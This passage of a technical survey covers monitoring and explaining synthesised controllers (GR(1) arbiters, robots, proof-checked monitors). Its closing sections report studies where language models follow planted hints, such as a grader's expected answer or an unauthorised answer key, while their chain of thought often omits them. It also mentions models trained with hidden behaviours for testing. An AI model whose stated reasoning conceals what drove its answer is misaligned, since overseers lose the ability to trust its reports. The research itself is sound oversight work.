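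The estimates depend on an assumption about the environment. The set of doors that keep opening must not depend on what the robot does, as long as it blocks none of them, and the time between openings of each of these doors must have some limit, though nobody has to know it. Under these conditions, Krishna and colleagues prove that each estimate tends to 1 for a door that keeps opening and to 0 for a door that doesn't, and that the robot almost surely settles on the right strategy. In theory this can take exponentially long, but in their benchmarks it took a few hundred steps at most.

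This doesn't contradict the proof about ugly traces, because the monitors never give a final verdict. The guarantee applies to the long run, so a supervisor who sees 0.9 at step 200 can't treat it as a 90 per cent probability. Another drawback is that the library doubles in size with each added assumption.

### What a known controller adds

The monitors described so far treat the arbiter as a black box that might do anything next. Bollig defines verdicts more generally, relative to a model of the system. The verdict is "satisfied" if the formula is true on every execution of the model that fits the observations. Whether a formula is monitorable then also depends on the model.

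With the request-driven arbiter's table as the model, the response formula is satisfied before the first step, because it has been proved true on every execution of the table. This answer is reliable only if the chip follows the table. In the faulty trace, it would be wrong from step 4 if process 2 never got its grant. A program can make a more sensitive check by comparing the chip's outputs with the table. When only process 2 makes a request at an idle printer, the table prescribes g2, but at step 4 the chip switched nothing on. The program finds the fault at that step, one step before the deadline monitor and two before the exclusion monitor.

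Knowing the controller can also let a monitor detect that a liveness goal is unreachable. Conner and colleagues reject strategies with traps before deployment, but if one were running anyway, a monitor with access to the strategy's state could report that the goal was unreachable as soon as the robot entered the trap. A monitor with access only to the robot's actions would have to keep waiting.

An observer can also use the model to infer events that no sensor records. In Bollig's terms, a fault is diagnosable if an observer can always eventually work out that it has happened. Suppose the printer runs out of paper and the arbiter has no signal for this. If an empty printer always stops accepting grants after a while, and nothing else makes it stop, the observer can infer that the paper has run out. If the signals look the same with and without paper, no monitor can detect the fault. In an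 intermediate case, every fault shows up eventually, but with no limit on the delay.

Once the engineer has a proved controller and a chip that follows it, the more useful questions are whether the assumptions still hold, which requests are open and which goal the controller is working towards. Asking whether the guarantees hold is no longer very informative.

### Watching the assumptions

Safety assumptions are easy to monitor because the monitor only has to store one step. *INPROVF* defines a violation as the inputs and outputs at one step and the inputs at the next that together break an assumption. On the Lego forklift, such a monitor would have immediately caught the failed assumption about turning.

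The assumptions need their own monitors, because a monitor for the whole specification can mislead the supervisor. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* describes an arbiter that must answer each request immediately, on the assumption that the two requests never come together. Its specification is an implication from the assumption to the guarantees. If both requests do come together, the assumption becomes permanently false, which makes the implication permanently true. An LTL3 monitor for the specification then outputs "satisfied" from that point on, even though the arbiter no longer has to answer any requests.

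After a violation, a supervisor needs to know what still applies. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) notes that existing ways of making controllers more robust give little control over which guarantees may weaken, or by how much. It describes an earlier method that uses the observed violation to learn weaker assumptions, then looks for guarantees that a controller can still meet under them. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) divides safety assumptions into two groups. The repair process may change assumptions about the results of the robot's own skills, such as where it ends up after a movement, but must leave the others, called "hard" assumptions, alone. If a monitor reports the broken assumption and its group, the supervisor can tell whether the robot may be able to repair its own specification or whether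 a person has to deal with the problem.

For a liveness assumption such as GF a, where a means that a printer is accessible and the formula says this keeps recurring, the monitor can report how long a has been false and how that compares with earlier gaps. An estimate like that of Krishna and colleagues can be shown beside these figures. Even a long gap does not violate the assumption, because the printer may become accessible again at the next step.

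### Which goal the controller is pursuing

A GR(1) controller must reach each of its goals infinitely often. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) explains how the standard algorithm builds such a controller from n partial strategies, one for each goal, and a counter that runs from 1 to n. While the counter is at j, the controller follows strategy j. When the controller reaches goal j, the counter moves to the next goal, returning to 1 after n.

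The algorithm also computes a rank for every state, which measures the distance to the current goal. At each step before the goal, the controller moves to a state with a lower rank, unless one of the liveness assumptions is false at that moment, in which case it may stay where it is. The synthesis tool therefore has the current goal, the distance to it and the assumption causing the delay, and it could keep all three for later questions.

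For example, the arbiter with the signal a may give grants only while the printer is accessible. Its two goals, in GR(1) form, are GF(¬r1 ∨ g1) and GF(¬r2 ∨ g2). If process 2 is waiting while a is off, the counter is at 2. A supervisor who asks what the arbiter is doing can then be told that it is trying to serve process 2 and is waiting for the printer to become accessible, which is far more useful than the answer "undecided".

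A supervisor can't tell from a rank of 3 how many steps the controller will take to reach its goal, because the controller can wait at the same rank for as long as the assumption stays false. The counter can also be meaningless. With no requests, both of the arbiter's goals hold trivially at every step, so the counter keeps cycling even though nothing is happening. If the counter stays at one goal for a long time and the controller is always waiting for the same assumption, the supervisor has a reason to look more closely. The environment may be stuck, or the controller may be keeping it stuck, as the forklift's controller did by standing still.

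Engineers can lose this information when they make a controller smaller. Some tools merge states that differ only in the counter, because the outputs stay correct. Conner and colleagues also merge states before they install a controller on a robot, and prove that the merged version produces the same outputs. Answering questions about goals would then require a table that links each merged state to the goals it came from. The "pending" flag in some of their specifications already shows an open obligation in readable form, because it stays on until an action the controller has started is complete.

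### What a query interface needs

To answer these questions, an interface needs a link from each controller state to the parts of the specification that it serves. Maoz and Ringert's transition labels and the goal counter both provide such a link. The interface also needs a monitor for each assumption and a record of the past. An LTL3 monitor can't replace that record, because its state contains only what matters for future verdicts. After the first double grant it outputs "violated", no matter how many more follow. For safety properties, *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* suggests counting the steps at which a violation occurs. If the interface also stored those step numbers, a supervisor could ask when the violations began.

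Sawyer, Bencomo and colleagues proposed something close to this, which they called "requirements reflection", in *Requirements-Aware Systems* (2010). Reflection lets a program inspect a representation of its own structure while it runs. They wanted systems to do the same with their requirements, so that a system could work out how far it was satisfying them and adapt when circumstances changed. Their paper was a research agenda, and the information was mainly for the system itself. A query interface needs the same representation but has to present it to a person. GR(1) controllers supply part of what was missing in 2010, because their requirements are formal and their states are already connected to particular goals.

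RTLola is a stream-monitoring language that researchers have used on drones. An engineer writes equations that compute new streams of values from the system's inputs and outputs, along with conditions that trigger a message. For the arbiter, she could define a stream that counts the steps since process 2's oldest unanswered request, and trigger a message when the count passes five. RTLola monitors run fast and handle numbers and history well, and the language's tools can calculate how much memory a monitor needs before it runs. However, a monitor checks only what the engineer specified in advance, and it can report the current goal only if the controller publishes its counter as a stream. Researchers in CPEC's project *C1* plan to combine stream monitoring with models of the system and interfaces for human oversight, and to build a compiler that verifies the monitors.

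New questions are harder to answer quickly than planned ones. A finished monitor only looks up one table entry at each step, but building it can take doubly exponential time and space. Bauer and colleagues avoid the second exponential increase by leaving out the step that makes the automata deterministic. Their program instead tracks every state the smaller automata could be in, which takes a little more work at each step. A supervisor who thinks of a new formula during an incident would probably want this version.

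The answer also has to reach the supervisor in time. The forklift runs at twenty steps a second, so if she takes three seconds to read an answer, the state it describes is sixty steps old when she finishes. Every answer should therefore include the step it refers to, and answers about the current goal should update while she reads them.

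## Asking why, why not and what if

A monitor can report that process 2 has been waiting for five steps. The department head will want to know why, whether the arbiter could have served her sooner, and what will happen if the other department keeps sending jobs. Each of these questions needs a different computation. If the synthesis tool reports, before anything runs, that no controller exists, explaining why takes another computation.

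### Why a task is impossible

The specification of the earlier arbiter with the access signal a is unrealizable because the environment can keep a off forever. Its four formulas are Exclusion (never both grants at once), Response 1 and Response 2 (each process eventually gets a grant after a request) and Access (no grants while a is off). An engineer with hundreds of formulas needs to know which ones conflict. An unrealizable core is a subset of the formulas that is unrealizable on its own. It is minimal if removing any one formula makes the rest realizable.

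The arbiter has only two minimal cores, Access with Response 1 and Access with Response 2, as Kress-Gazit and Torfah also find. Each pair is unrealizable. Every core must contain Access, because the alternating arbiter satisfies all the other formulas. Every core must also contain at least one of the two response formulas, because an arbiter that never grants anything satisfies the rest. Exclusion is in neither minimal core, so the engineer does not need to change it.

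A simple tool finds a core by removing formulas one at a time. If the remaining formulas are still unrealizable, it discards the removed formula, and otherwise it puts the formula back. If it tries the arbiter's four formulas in the order Exclusion, Response 1, Response 2, Access, it discards the first two and keeps the last two. An engineer who repairs only this conflict will still have an unrealizable specification because of process 1. The tools that come with *Spectra* use a more elaborate search and highlight the core in the editor, but they also look for only one core that cannot shrink further.

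A counterstrategy is a winning strategy for the environment, and it shows how the conflict unfolds. The tool computes it by solving the synthesis game for the environment. For the arbiter, the counterstrategy has two states. The environment sends r1 with a off at the first step, then keeps every input off. These inputs don't depend on the arbiter's outputs, so a single input sequence explains the failure.

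Some failures cannot be explained by a fixed sequence of inputs. Suppose an arbiter had to announce, one step ahead, whether process 1 will make a request. For any fixed sequence of requests, some sequence of announcements is correct, but the environment can make every announcement wrong by waiting for it and then doing the opposite.

Kress-Gazit and Torfah offer two repairs for the arbiter, and both need care. The assumption GF a works if the arbiter sees a before it decides on a grant. In their formal setting, however, the system moves first in each round, so the environment can switch a off whenever the arbiter gives a grant and leave it on otherwise. Any grant then breaks the access rule, and if the arbiter never gives one, its requests go unanswered while a stays on.

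The other repair weakens the guarantees. Response 1 becomes G(r1 → (¬a ∨ g2) W g1), and Response 2 changes in the same way. After a request, process 1 can now be kept waiting only while the printer is inaccessible or process 2 has it. An arbiter can still satisfy both formulas by giving process 2 the printer at every accessible step, so process 1 can wait forever.

Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013), in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, automate the search for assumptions that rule out a counterstrategy. They note that more than one assumption can work. "The printer is accessible infinitely often", "the printer is always accessible" and "process 1 never makes a request" would each rule out the counterstrategy above, so someone who knows the printer has to choose among them.

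An engineer can also use cores to answer "why not?" questions about an existing controller. Suppose the head of department 2 asks why the arbiter can't always grant her requests immediately. The engineer adds G(r2 → g2) to the three original formulas, and the specification becomes unrealizable. The core consists of the new formula, Exclusion and Response 1, because department 1 would never get the printer if department 2 made a request at every step. If she instead asks why department 1 goes first when both make a request, the engineer can add a rule that puts department 2 first when the printer is idle. Synthesis then succeeds, so the correct answer is that the specification never required department 1 to go first.

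### Tracing a failure back to the user's words

A core made of formulas is little help to someone who gave the robot its task in English. *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Raman, Lignos and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that takes commands in ordinary English and, when it cannot carry one out, explains why in English. *Provably correct reactive control from natural language* (Lignos, Raman and colleagues, 2015) describes an extended version.

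The system keeps a record, called a generation tree, of how each sentence became logic. "Go to the lounge" is the root of one tree. Below it is the system's reading of the sentence, "Visit 'lounge'", and the leaves are three formulas about a memory bit m:

- ¬m at the start. The robot has not yet visited the lounge.
- G(X m ↔ (m ∨ X lounge)). The bit switches on when the robot enters the lounge and stays on.
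- GF m. The goal is to have the bit on infinitely often, which one visit achieves for good.

The memory bit is there because GR(1) goals must have the form "infinitely often". If synthesis fails, the system finds a minimal core of formulas and traces them up the tree to the sentences they came from.

In one hospital example, the robot must start in a central hallway, avoid the lounge, always keep its camera on, and never use the camera in a restricted area. Every room except the lounge, closet and kitchen is restricted. These instructions conflict, and the explanation includes all four. The instruction to avoid the lounge matters because the robot could otherwise move there in its first step and switch on the camera without breaking any rule. The rule about restricted areas expands into a separate formula for each restricted room, but the explanation mentions only the three hallways, which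 cause the conflict.

This task is unsatisfiable, meaning the robot would fail in any environment. For such tasks, the system writes the first few steps as a propositional formula, and a SAT solver returns a minimal conflicting part. Unrealizable tasks are harder because the robot could succeed if the environment cooperated. For these, the system takes the harmful inputs from a counterstrategy where it can. Otherwise, it removes formulas one at a time, which is slower.

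A robot can fail by running out of legal moves (deadlock) or by moving forever without being able to reach a goal (livelock). The arbiter without access is in a livelock. Raman and Kress-Gazit's *Automated Feedback For Unachievable High-Level Robot Behaviors* gives an example of deadlock in a firefighting robot. The robot must radio for help and stay put when it sees a person, and it must leave the porch unless it is carrying a hazardous item. The original specification assumes that nobody appears while the robot is on the porch. If the engineer deletes that assumption, a person on the porch forces the robot both to stay and to leave.

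The tool finds deadlocks by working backwards. It starts with the states in which the environment can leave the robot without a legal move, adds the states from which the environment can force the robot into one of those, and repeats this until there are no more states to add. If the resulting set includes an initial state, the task can fail from there.

When a task is unrealizable, users can explore the problem in a game where they play the robot and the tool plays the environment. For example, if the commands are "Follow me" and "Avoid the kitchen", the simulated person walks into the kitchen. When the user tries to follow, the tool blocks the move and shows the sentence that forbids it. The tool finds that sentence by computing a core for a single step from the current state, the attempted move and the safety rules.

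The robot also answers "What are you doing?" while it runs. It looks up the controller's current goal, and the generation tree turns that goal back into words, such as "I'm currently trying to 'visit kitchen'". If the command was to go to all patient rooms, the robot names the particular room. But if a ban on the dining room forces a detour through the study, the robot still mentions only the kitchen. The single-step check from the game could explain the detour by testing a move into the dining room and reporting the rule that move breaks.

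Fourteen people tried the language interface in a simulated search-and-rescue mission, and all of them completed it. The robot understood 526 of the 559 commands that Lignos and colleagues analysed, or 94 per cent. The study did not test whether people understood the robot's explanations or could use them to repair a task.

For planners, *Why Can't You Do That HAL?* describes a related approach that uses simplified versions of a planning problem to explain briefly why no plan exists.

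### Asking the user for a missing fact

Sometimes synthesis fails because the robot's map is incomplete, and the person giving the command knows what is missing. *Robot-Initiated Specification Repair through Grounded Language Interaction* (2017) describes a robot that asks about its environment assumptions. *Resolving Ambiguity via Dialogue to Correct Unsynthesizable Controllers for Free-Flying Robots* (Rosser, Arkin and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea with a simulation of Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot that flies inside the International Space Station.

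In the main example, Astrobee is in the Kibo module. Its map lists Kibo, Harmony and Columbus, and a person has told it that Kibo is connected to Harmony. The person then tells it to go to Columbus. No controller can do this, because the map contains no route there. The robot adds one possible connection to a copy of its map and runs synthesis again. If synthesis fails again, it tries the next connection without asking the person anything. If synthesis succeeds, it asks whether the connection is real.

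Astrobee first asked whether Kibo was connected to Columbus, and the answer was no. It then asked whether Harmony was connected to Columbus, and when the answer was yes, it flew through Harmony to Columbus. The first question took about seven seconds to produce. Filtering the hypotheses through synthesis means the person isn't asked questions that could not help.

The method doesn't protect against a wrong answer. A connection between Kibo and Columbus would also have made the task possible, so if someone had carelessly said yes to it, the robot would have received a proved controller for a route that doesn't exist. The method can supply only one missing connection at a time. Rosser and colleagues ran three prepared scenarios with a vocabulary of 16 words, and they did no user study.

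### Summarising when a system acts

"When do you grant process 2?" is a question about a general pattern. Bradley Hayes and Julie Shah (2017) answer such questions with a short Boolean description of the states in which a controller takes a given action. Programmers annotate the robot's code, and the system learns a model of the task and of the robot's policy from demonstrations. It then looks for an expression that covers most of the relevant states and converts it into text. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) summarise this approach in *ASQ-IT* and compare it with their own.

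The request-driven arbiter shows how a table becomes a sentence. Let w1 and w2 mean that process 1 or process 2 is already waiting. The table has twelve combinations of state and requests, and g2 is on in five of them:

| Waiting | Requests |
|---|---|
| process 2 | none |
| process 2 | r1 |
| process 2 | r2 |
| process 2 | r1 and r2 |
| nobody | r2 |

The requests make no difference in the first four rows, so those rows merge into w2. The last row becomes ¬w1 ∧ ¬r1 ∧ r2. The summary is w2 ∨ (¬w1 ∧ ¬r1 ∧ r2), which means "I grant process 2 when it is waiting, or when it makes a request and process 1 is neither waiting nor making one."

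A summary based on a log depends on what happened while the log was running. Suppose the log covers a quiet morning when the two departments never make a request at the same time, so nobody has to wait. The shortest expression that fits this log is r2, which gives the sentence "I grant process 2 whenever it makes a request." That is true of every recorded step, but it becomes false as soon as both departments want the printer at once. A summary that covers only "most" states may also leave out the very exceptions a supervisor is asking about.

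An engineer who has the controller itself can avoid the gaps in a log by using query checking, an older technique from formal verification. She writes a formula with a placeholder, such as G(? → g2), and the tool finds an expression for the placeholder that makes the formula true of the system. For the arbiter's table, the summary above is the most general such expression over these four signals.

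### Finding examples on request

People can also ask to see the behaviour. Amitai, Avni and Amir (2023) describe a system, first presented as ASQ-IT, that retrieves video clips of a trained agent that match a user's description. Most of their examples show the agent driving in traffic on a simulated highway.

An engineer first records the agent in many simulated runs. A domain expert chooses predicates, such as "in lane 1" or "behind another car", and a program labels every frame with the predicates that are true in it. To make a query, the user uses drop-down menus to pick a start state, an end state and a constraint on what happens in between. ASQ-IT translates these choices into LTLf, a version of linear temporal logic for finite traces. Because a clip has an end, each formula is either true or false of it.

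For example, a user might ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car and stays behind a car until it reaches lane 4. The formula is:

(lane1 ∧ behind) ∧ X(behind U lane4)

The highway menus allow 30,000 different queries. Amitai and colleagues chose menus because the descriptions people typed freely in pilot studies were often too vague. One description, from another game, was of a frog that "takes time before jumping on a log".

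The search reads the recording at most twice. One automaton reads forwards until some stretch ending at the current frame satisfies the query. That frame is the end of the clip, and a second automaton reads backwards from it to find the beginning. On the faulty arbiter's six-step trace, a query for "both processes make a request, and later process 2 gets a grant" would be (r1 ∧ r2) ∧ F g2. The forward search stops at step 3 and the backward search at step 2, so the clip consists of those two steps. The search then resumes at step 4 and finds nothing more.

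In the first user study, 40 people with no background in AI matched queries to videos or descriptions in six multiple-choice questions with four options each. They did significantly better than chance on every question, and about 90 per cent chose the correct answer on each of four questions. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or ignoring the constraint. The questions tested only whether people could recognise the right query.

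The second study tested whether the queries help people find a fault. The researchers combined two trained agents so that a trigger event, such as being in lane 2 below another car, switched control from one to the other. Thirteen people who had taken a course in AI or machine learning tried to identify the triggers. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five watched videos chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that picks out important moments.

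All eight ASQ-IT users identified the first trigger from a list of four. For the second fault, where the car began trying to cause collisions, they had to propose a trigger themselves and then test it. Six revised their first hypothesis, and four of those six improved their score. Five of the eight named the exact trigger at some point, and four submitted it as their final answer. In the other group, only one person revised a hypothesis, and her score went down. Three of the five gave up a correct hypothesis for a vaguer one.

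The groups are too small for a reliable estimate of the difference, and one of the researchers sat with each participant. Still, the recordings suggest why queries help. ASQ-IT users could ask for the situation they suspected, while the others had to wait for it to appear. However, ASQ-IT searches only recorded runs, so finding no clip of a collision doesn't show that the agent never collides.

### Causes in a trace

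"Why did this happen?" asks about one event in one run. A common answer is counterfactual: A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl turned this idea into a formal definition, which Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021), in *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, survey along with its uses in verification. Simplified, a set of facts X is a cause of an effect if three conditions hold:

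1. X and the effect both actually happened.
2. Changing the values in X, and letting everything that depends on them follow, would have prevented the effect.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

Consider an arbiter that gives no grants while a is off and serves process 1 first if both are waiting.

| Step | Access | Requests | Grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | r1, r2 | none |
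| 2 | on | none | g1 |
| 3 | on | none | g2 |

The head of department 2 asks why she had to wait until step 3 for the printer. If r1 (the request from department 1) had been off at step 1, she would have had the printer at step 2. If a (access) had been on at step 1, process 1 would have gone first and she would also have had the printer at step 2. The request from department 1 and the lack of access are therefore each a cause of the wait.

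The result is different if she asks why she got nothing at step 1. Without r1, the printer would still have been inaccessible. If the printer had been accessible but r1 had remained, process 1 would have got the grant. Making both changes would have given her the printer immediately, so by the three conditions above, r1 and the printer's inaccessibility together form the cause.

Other versions of the definition count each fact as a cause by itself. In these versions, the questioner can first change some other values, as long as the effect remains, and then test whether one more change removes it. With r1 already off, switching a on gives her the grant, so the lack of access counts as a cause, and by the same reasoning so does r1. Baier and colleagues note that Halpern and Pearl's second condition has had several versions over 20 years, so a tool should state which one it uses.

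Testing one change takes little computation, because a program only has to run the arbiter again on the altered inputs. Testing every combination takes far more. Ten steps with three inputs each give 30 values, which have more than a billion subsets. A program can start with the 30 single changes and the 435 pairs, but if none of these prevents the effect, it has to test larger sets. Practical tools therefore limit the size of the sets or use an approximation.

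Engineers also use these definitions to locate faults in a trace without rerunning the system. In the faulty arbiter's trace, switching off either grant at step 6 would have avoided the double grant, so a tool would mark both grants. The marks show where the rule was broken, but not why the chip switched on both grants. Rerunning the arbiter's table would not explain that either, because the chip no longer follows the table.

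### Trying out hypothetical inputs

To answer "What would you do if …?", a program copies the controller's current state and runs the copy on the inputs the supervisor asks about, while the real controller keeps running. Suppose the request-driven arbiter is idle, and the head of department 2 worries that department 1 always goes first. She asks what would happen if both departments made a request at every step. According to the table, the grants would be g1, g2, g1, g2 and so on. Department 1's priority matters only at the first step, because after that the other department is always waiting and goes next.

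This answer covers one possible future. If she asks whether she could ever wait longer than one step, the program has to consider every sequence of requests, which a model checker can do. If a hypothetical breaks one of the specification's assumptions, the proof doesn't apply, and some synthesised controllers have no transition for the input.

A robot's sensor readings depend on where it has moved, so listing the inputs isn't enough. The program needs a simulator, and its answer is only as accurate as the simulator's model of the world. A question about what the robot would do if somebody blocked the corridor also requires an assumption about how that person would react when the robot approached. If the policy or the environment involves chance, the program has to run the scenario many times and report how often each outcome occurs.

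### Grading systems by the questions they answer

IEEE 7001, a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems from 2021, makes some of these questions part of a grading scheme. It defines levels from 0 to 5 separately for different groups, including users, bystanders, safety certifiers and accident investigators. In outline, the levels for users are as follows, with examples for the arbiter:

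| Level | What the system offers its users | Example for the arbiter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No transparency | A box with no manual |
| 1 | Information about how it works and behaves | A manual that says who goes first |
| 2 | Interactive training material | A simulated arbiter to practise on |
| 3 | A brief explanation, on request, of what it has just done | "Process 2 is waiting because process 1 asked at the same time" |
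| 4 | A brief explanation, on request, of what it would do in a given situation | The grants it would give if both kept asking |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs | A display that reports more when queues grow |

The order of the levels doesn't always match the difficulty of the computation. For the arbiter, the hypothetical question at level 4 takes a few table lookups, while the "why" question at level 3 can require a search through many combinations of inputs. For a robot that needs a simulator to answer hypothetical questions, level 4 may well be harder. The user levels also leave out "Why can't you do this?", which a supervisor has to ask before there is any behaviour to explain. The levels grade the kinds of explanation a system offers, so a high level doesn't by itself show that the explanations are faithful.

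## When an answer can be trusted

A supervisor needs to know what evidence supports an answer before she acts on it, because a wrong answer can be as brief and readable as a right one. Some answers come with evidence that another program can check. Others come from a simplified model of the system, which may differ from the real system in the respects that matter. An answer can also be a language model's description of its own behaviour, sometimes with no evidence to support it.

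### Verdicts with proofs

The monitors described so far give verdicts without reasons. Anyone can find the double grant in a six-step trace by eye, but with a long formula and a million steps, the supervisor has to trust that the monitor's algorithm is correct and correctly implemented. *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (Lima, Herasimau and colleagues) describes Explanator2, a monitor that returns a proof with every verdict.

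The tool works with metric temporal logic (MTL), which adds time limits to the temporal operators and includes operators about the past. At every step, the tool evaluates a formula and returns a tree that proves the formula true or false at that step. The leaves are facts from the trace, and every other node applies a rule for one operator. For example, "A or B" is false at a step if A and B are both false then.

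In the faulty arbiter's trace, process 2 made a request at step 4 and got no grant at step 4 or 5. This broke the deadline r2 → (g2 ∨ X g2), and the proof looks like this:

- r2 → (g2 ∨ X g2) is false at step 4, because the first half is true and the second half is false.
  - r2 is true at step 4 (from the trace).
  - g2 ∨ X g2 is false at step 4, because both parts are false.
    - g2 is false at step 4 (from the trace).
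    - X g2 is false at step 4, because g2 is false at the next step.
      - g2 is false at step 5 (from the trace).

A supervisor can check this verdict by looking up three entries in the log. She can ignore process 1, because neither r1 nor g1 appears in the tree.

A separate program checks the monitor's proofs, so a supervisor doesn't have to trust the monitor. If a bug in the monitor produces an invalid proof, the checker rejects it. Lima and colleagues proved the checker correct with Isabelle, a proof assistant. The checking code is longer than the monitor, at about 6,900 lines compared with about 4,000, though that includes a second checker that tests whether a proof is as short as possible. Checking is optional because it slows the tool down.

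The monitor looks for the smallest proof because small proofs tend to be easier to understand, but a small proof can omit part of what went wrong. Suppose an arbiter switches on both grants while the printer is inaccessible, which breaks the rule ¬a → (¬g1 ∧ ¬g2). One forbidden grant is enough to prove the violation, so the proof mentions only g1 or only g2. An engineer who fixed only that grant would soon see another violation.

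The tool also requires a time limit on operators about the future, which excludes properties such as "process 2 eventually gets a grant". A proof explains only the verdict, so the tree above shows that the arbiter missed its deadline but not why the chip behaved that way. If the log is wrong, the proof describes a trace that never happened.

Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel extended the method to formulas about data. Their tool *WHYMON* gives a separate explanation of why each assignment of values satisfies or violates the formula. If a rule applies to "every process p", for instance, an engineer could see which of 200 processes had waited too long.

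### Explanations from the proof behind a program

Unlike a monitor's proof, which covers a single run, a tool's proof about a program it has written covers every run. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center used such proofs to explain the code.

*Traceability Through Automatic Program Generation*, by Richardson and Green, describes an extension of Amphion/NAV, a system that extracts programs from mathematical proofs. Engineers attached an explanation to each axiom, and the system carried the explanations along as it derived new formulas. Every statement in the resulting program was linked to the axioms and the parts of the specification that helped produce it. Because these links record how the program was derived, nobody has to reconstruct the reasons afterwards. But adding the links meant modifying the entire synthesis system.

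Richardson and Green therefore tried a cheaper method. They changed one line of the specification, ran the synthesis again and looked at which lines of the program changed. They illustrate it with a translator that turns "Ceci n'est pas une pomme" into "This is not an apple". Replacing *pomme* with *banane* gives "This is not a banana", so "apple" must come from *pomme*. (By the same test "an" also depends on *pomme*, although they link it only to *une*.)

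Researchers tried 67 changes to a simplified specification for part of the Deep Space 1 probe's attitude control. Synthesis failed for 18 of the changes and produced the same program for another 19. The other 30 linked 143 of the program's 235 lines to the specification. The remaining lines may also depend on the specification, since the method finds only the connections that the chosen changes reveal.

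Denney and Venkatesan, in *A Generic Software Safety Document Generator*, worked with two synthesis systems too complex to be trusted as a whole, so a theorem prover checked each generated program separately. Their tool translates the conditions the prover must establish into English. Suppose a program declares an array a with ten places at line 1, sets x to 0 at line 2, and writes to a[x] at line 3. The tool's explanation is that x gets its value at line 2, that this value lies between 0 and 9, and that the access is therefore within the bounds declared at line 1.

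If the engineer asks instead whether the program ever uses a variable before giving it a value, the explanation for line 3 is only that x received one at line 2. Neither explanation shows that line 3 writes the right value. The proof checker also doesn't examine the templates that produce the sentences, so a faulty template could put a false sentence next to a valid proof.

### How well a simplified model matches the system

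When no proof is available, an explanation often comes from a simpler model that imitates the system. The simpler model's fidelity is the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the system. This share depends heavily on which cases the engineer tests.

The previous section gave a summary based on a quiet morning: "I grant process 2 whenever it makes a request." Suppose an engineer tests it on a log of 1,000 steps that starts with an idle printer. Process 2 alone makes a request on 40 steps. On one other step both make a request, and the next step has no requests. The summary is wrong about the step with both requests, when process 1 goes first, and about the next step, when process 2 gets its delayed grant. It is right about the other 998, so its fidelity is 99.8 per cent. But if the head of department 2 wants to know what happens when both departments need an idle printer, the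 summary gives her the wrong answer every time.

High fidelity can also mean that the system is easy to predict anyway. Someone who always guessed that g2 is off would be right on 95.9 per cent of these steps. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measure how much an explanation improves predictions, as a share of the greatest possible improvement:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

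For the arbiter's summary, the formula gives (0.998 − 0.959) / (1 − 0.959), or about 0.95. Even with this correction for easy predictions, the summary scores very well despite being wrong about simultaneous requests. Only different test cases would expose the error.

Mayne and colleagues discuss several ways to choose test cases badly. Cases that change only one feature at a time miss interactions between features. Random edits can produce nonsense, such as a patient with inconsistent medical data. And if the cases are too different from the original, they test other knowledge. For example, a model's explanation might be that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs more grams. To predict from this how the model will compare a pea with a dollar bill, someone would also need to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. Mayne and colleagues use real records that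 differ from the original in at most two features. This keeps the cases realistic, though combinations that are rare in the data will also be rare in the test.

Some tools produce explanations of a neural network's behaviour from its activations, the numbers inside the network while it runs. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three such tools on unexpected behaviour they had found in language models. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to describe a function randomNum(max, min). For the inputs 10 and 2, it gave the range as 2 to 9, but the code returns 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 when the parameters were renamed a and b, so the misleading names were probably the cause.

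The researchers then gave another language model a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked it whether the edit would change the behaviour. Access to the tools did not improve its predictions. The tools' output usually described both the feature and the behaviour but almost never stated that one caused the other. For one tool, an explicit causal statement appeared in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

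The same kinds of tools have helped in earlier tests, where researchers deliberately trained a hidden behaviour into a model. The new result suggests that they may not help as much with behaviour that arises by itself. Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone with access to the model can simply run the edited prompt. A supervisor who can try the case she is worried about should do so before relying on a description of it.

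### Stated reasoning

Many language models write a chain of thought, a text of intermediate steps, before they answer. This text may leave out something that determined the answer, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached it. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the model's actual reasoning.

In the usual test, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a professor's supposed opinion. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

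In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and more explicit hints. The models' acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8 per cent this time, which Young attributes to the different hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Larger models were not consistently more faithful.

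The scoring method also mattered a lot. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge each chain of thought, and compared this with a procedure that searched for keywords first and sent only the unclear cases to three other models. The table shows the percentage of hint-influenced answers that each method counted as faithful.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords first |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5 | 68.6 |
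| A professor's opinion | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| An answer key obtained without authorisation | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The keyword search counts any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. A model can mention the professor and then justify the same answer on other grounds. The hint also may not have caused some of the switches, because each model answered each version of a question only once and a small change in wording can change an answer.

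Supervisors who see only the final answer learn even less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used a keyword search to look for mentions of the hint in 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the model's answer. In 55.4 per cent of the cases, the search found a mention in the chain of thought but not in the answer, and in 11.8 per cent it found none in either.

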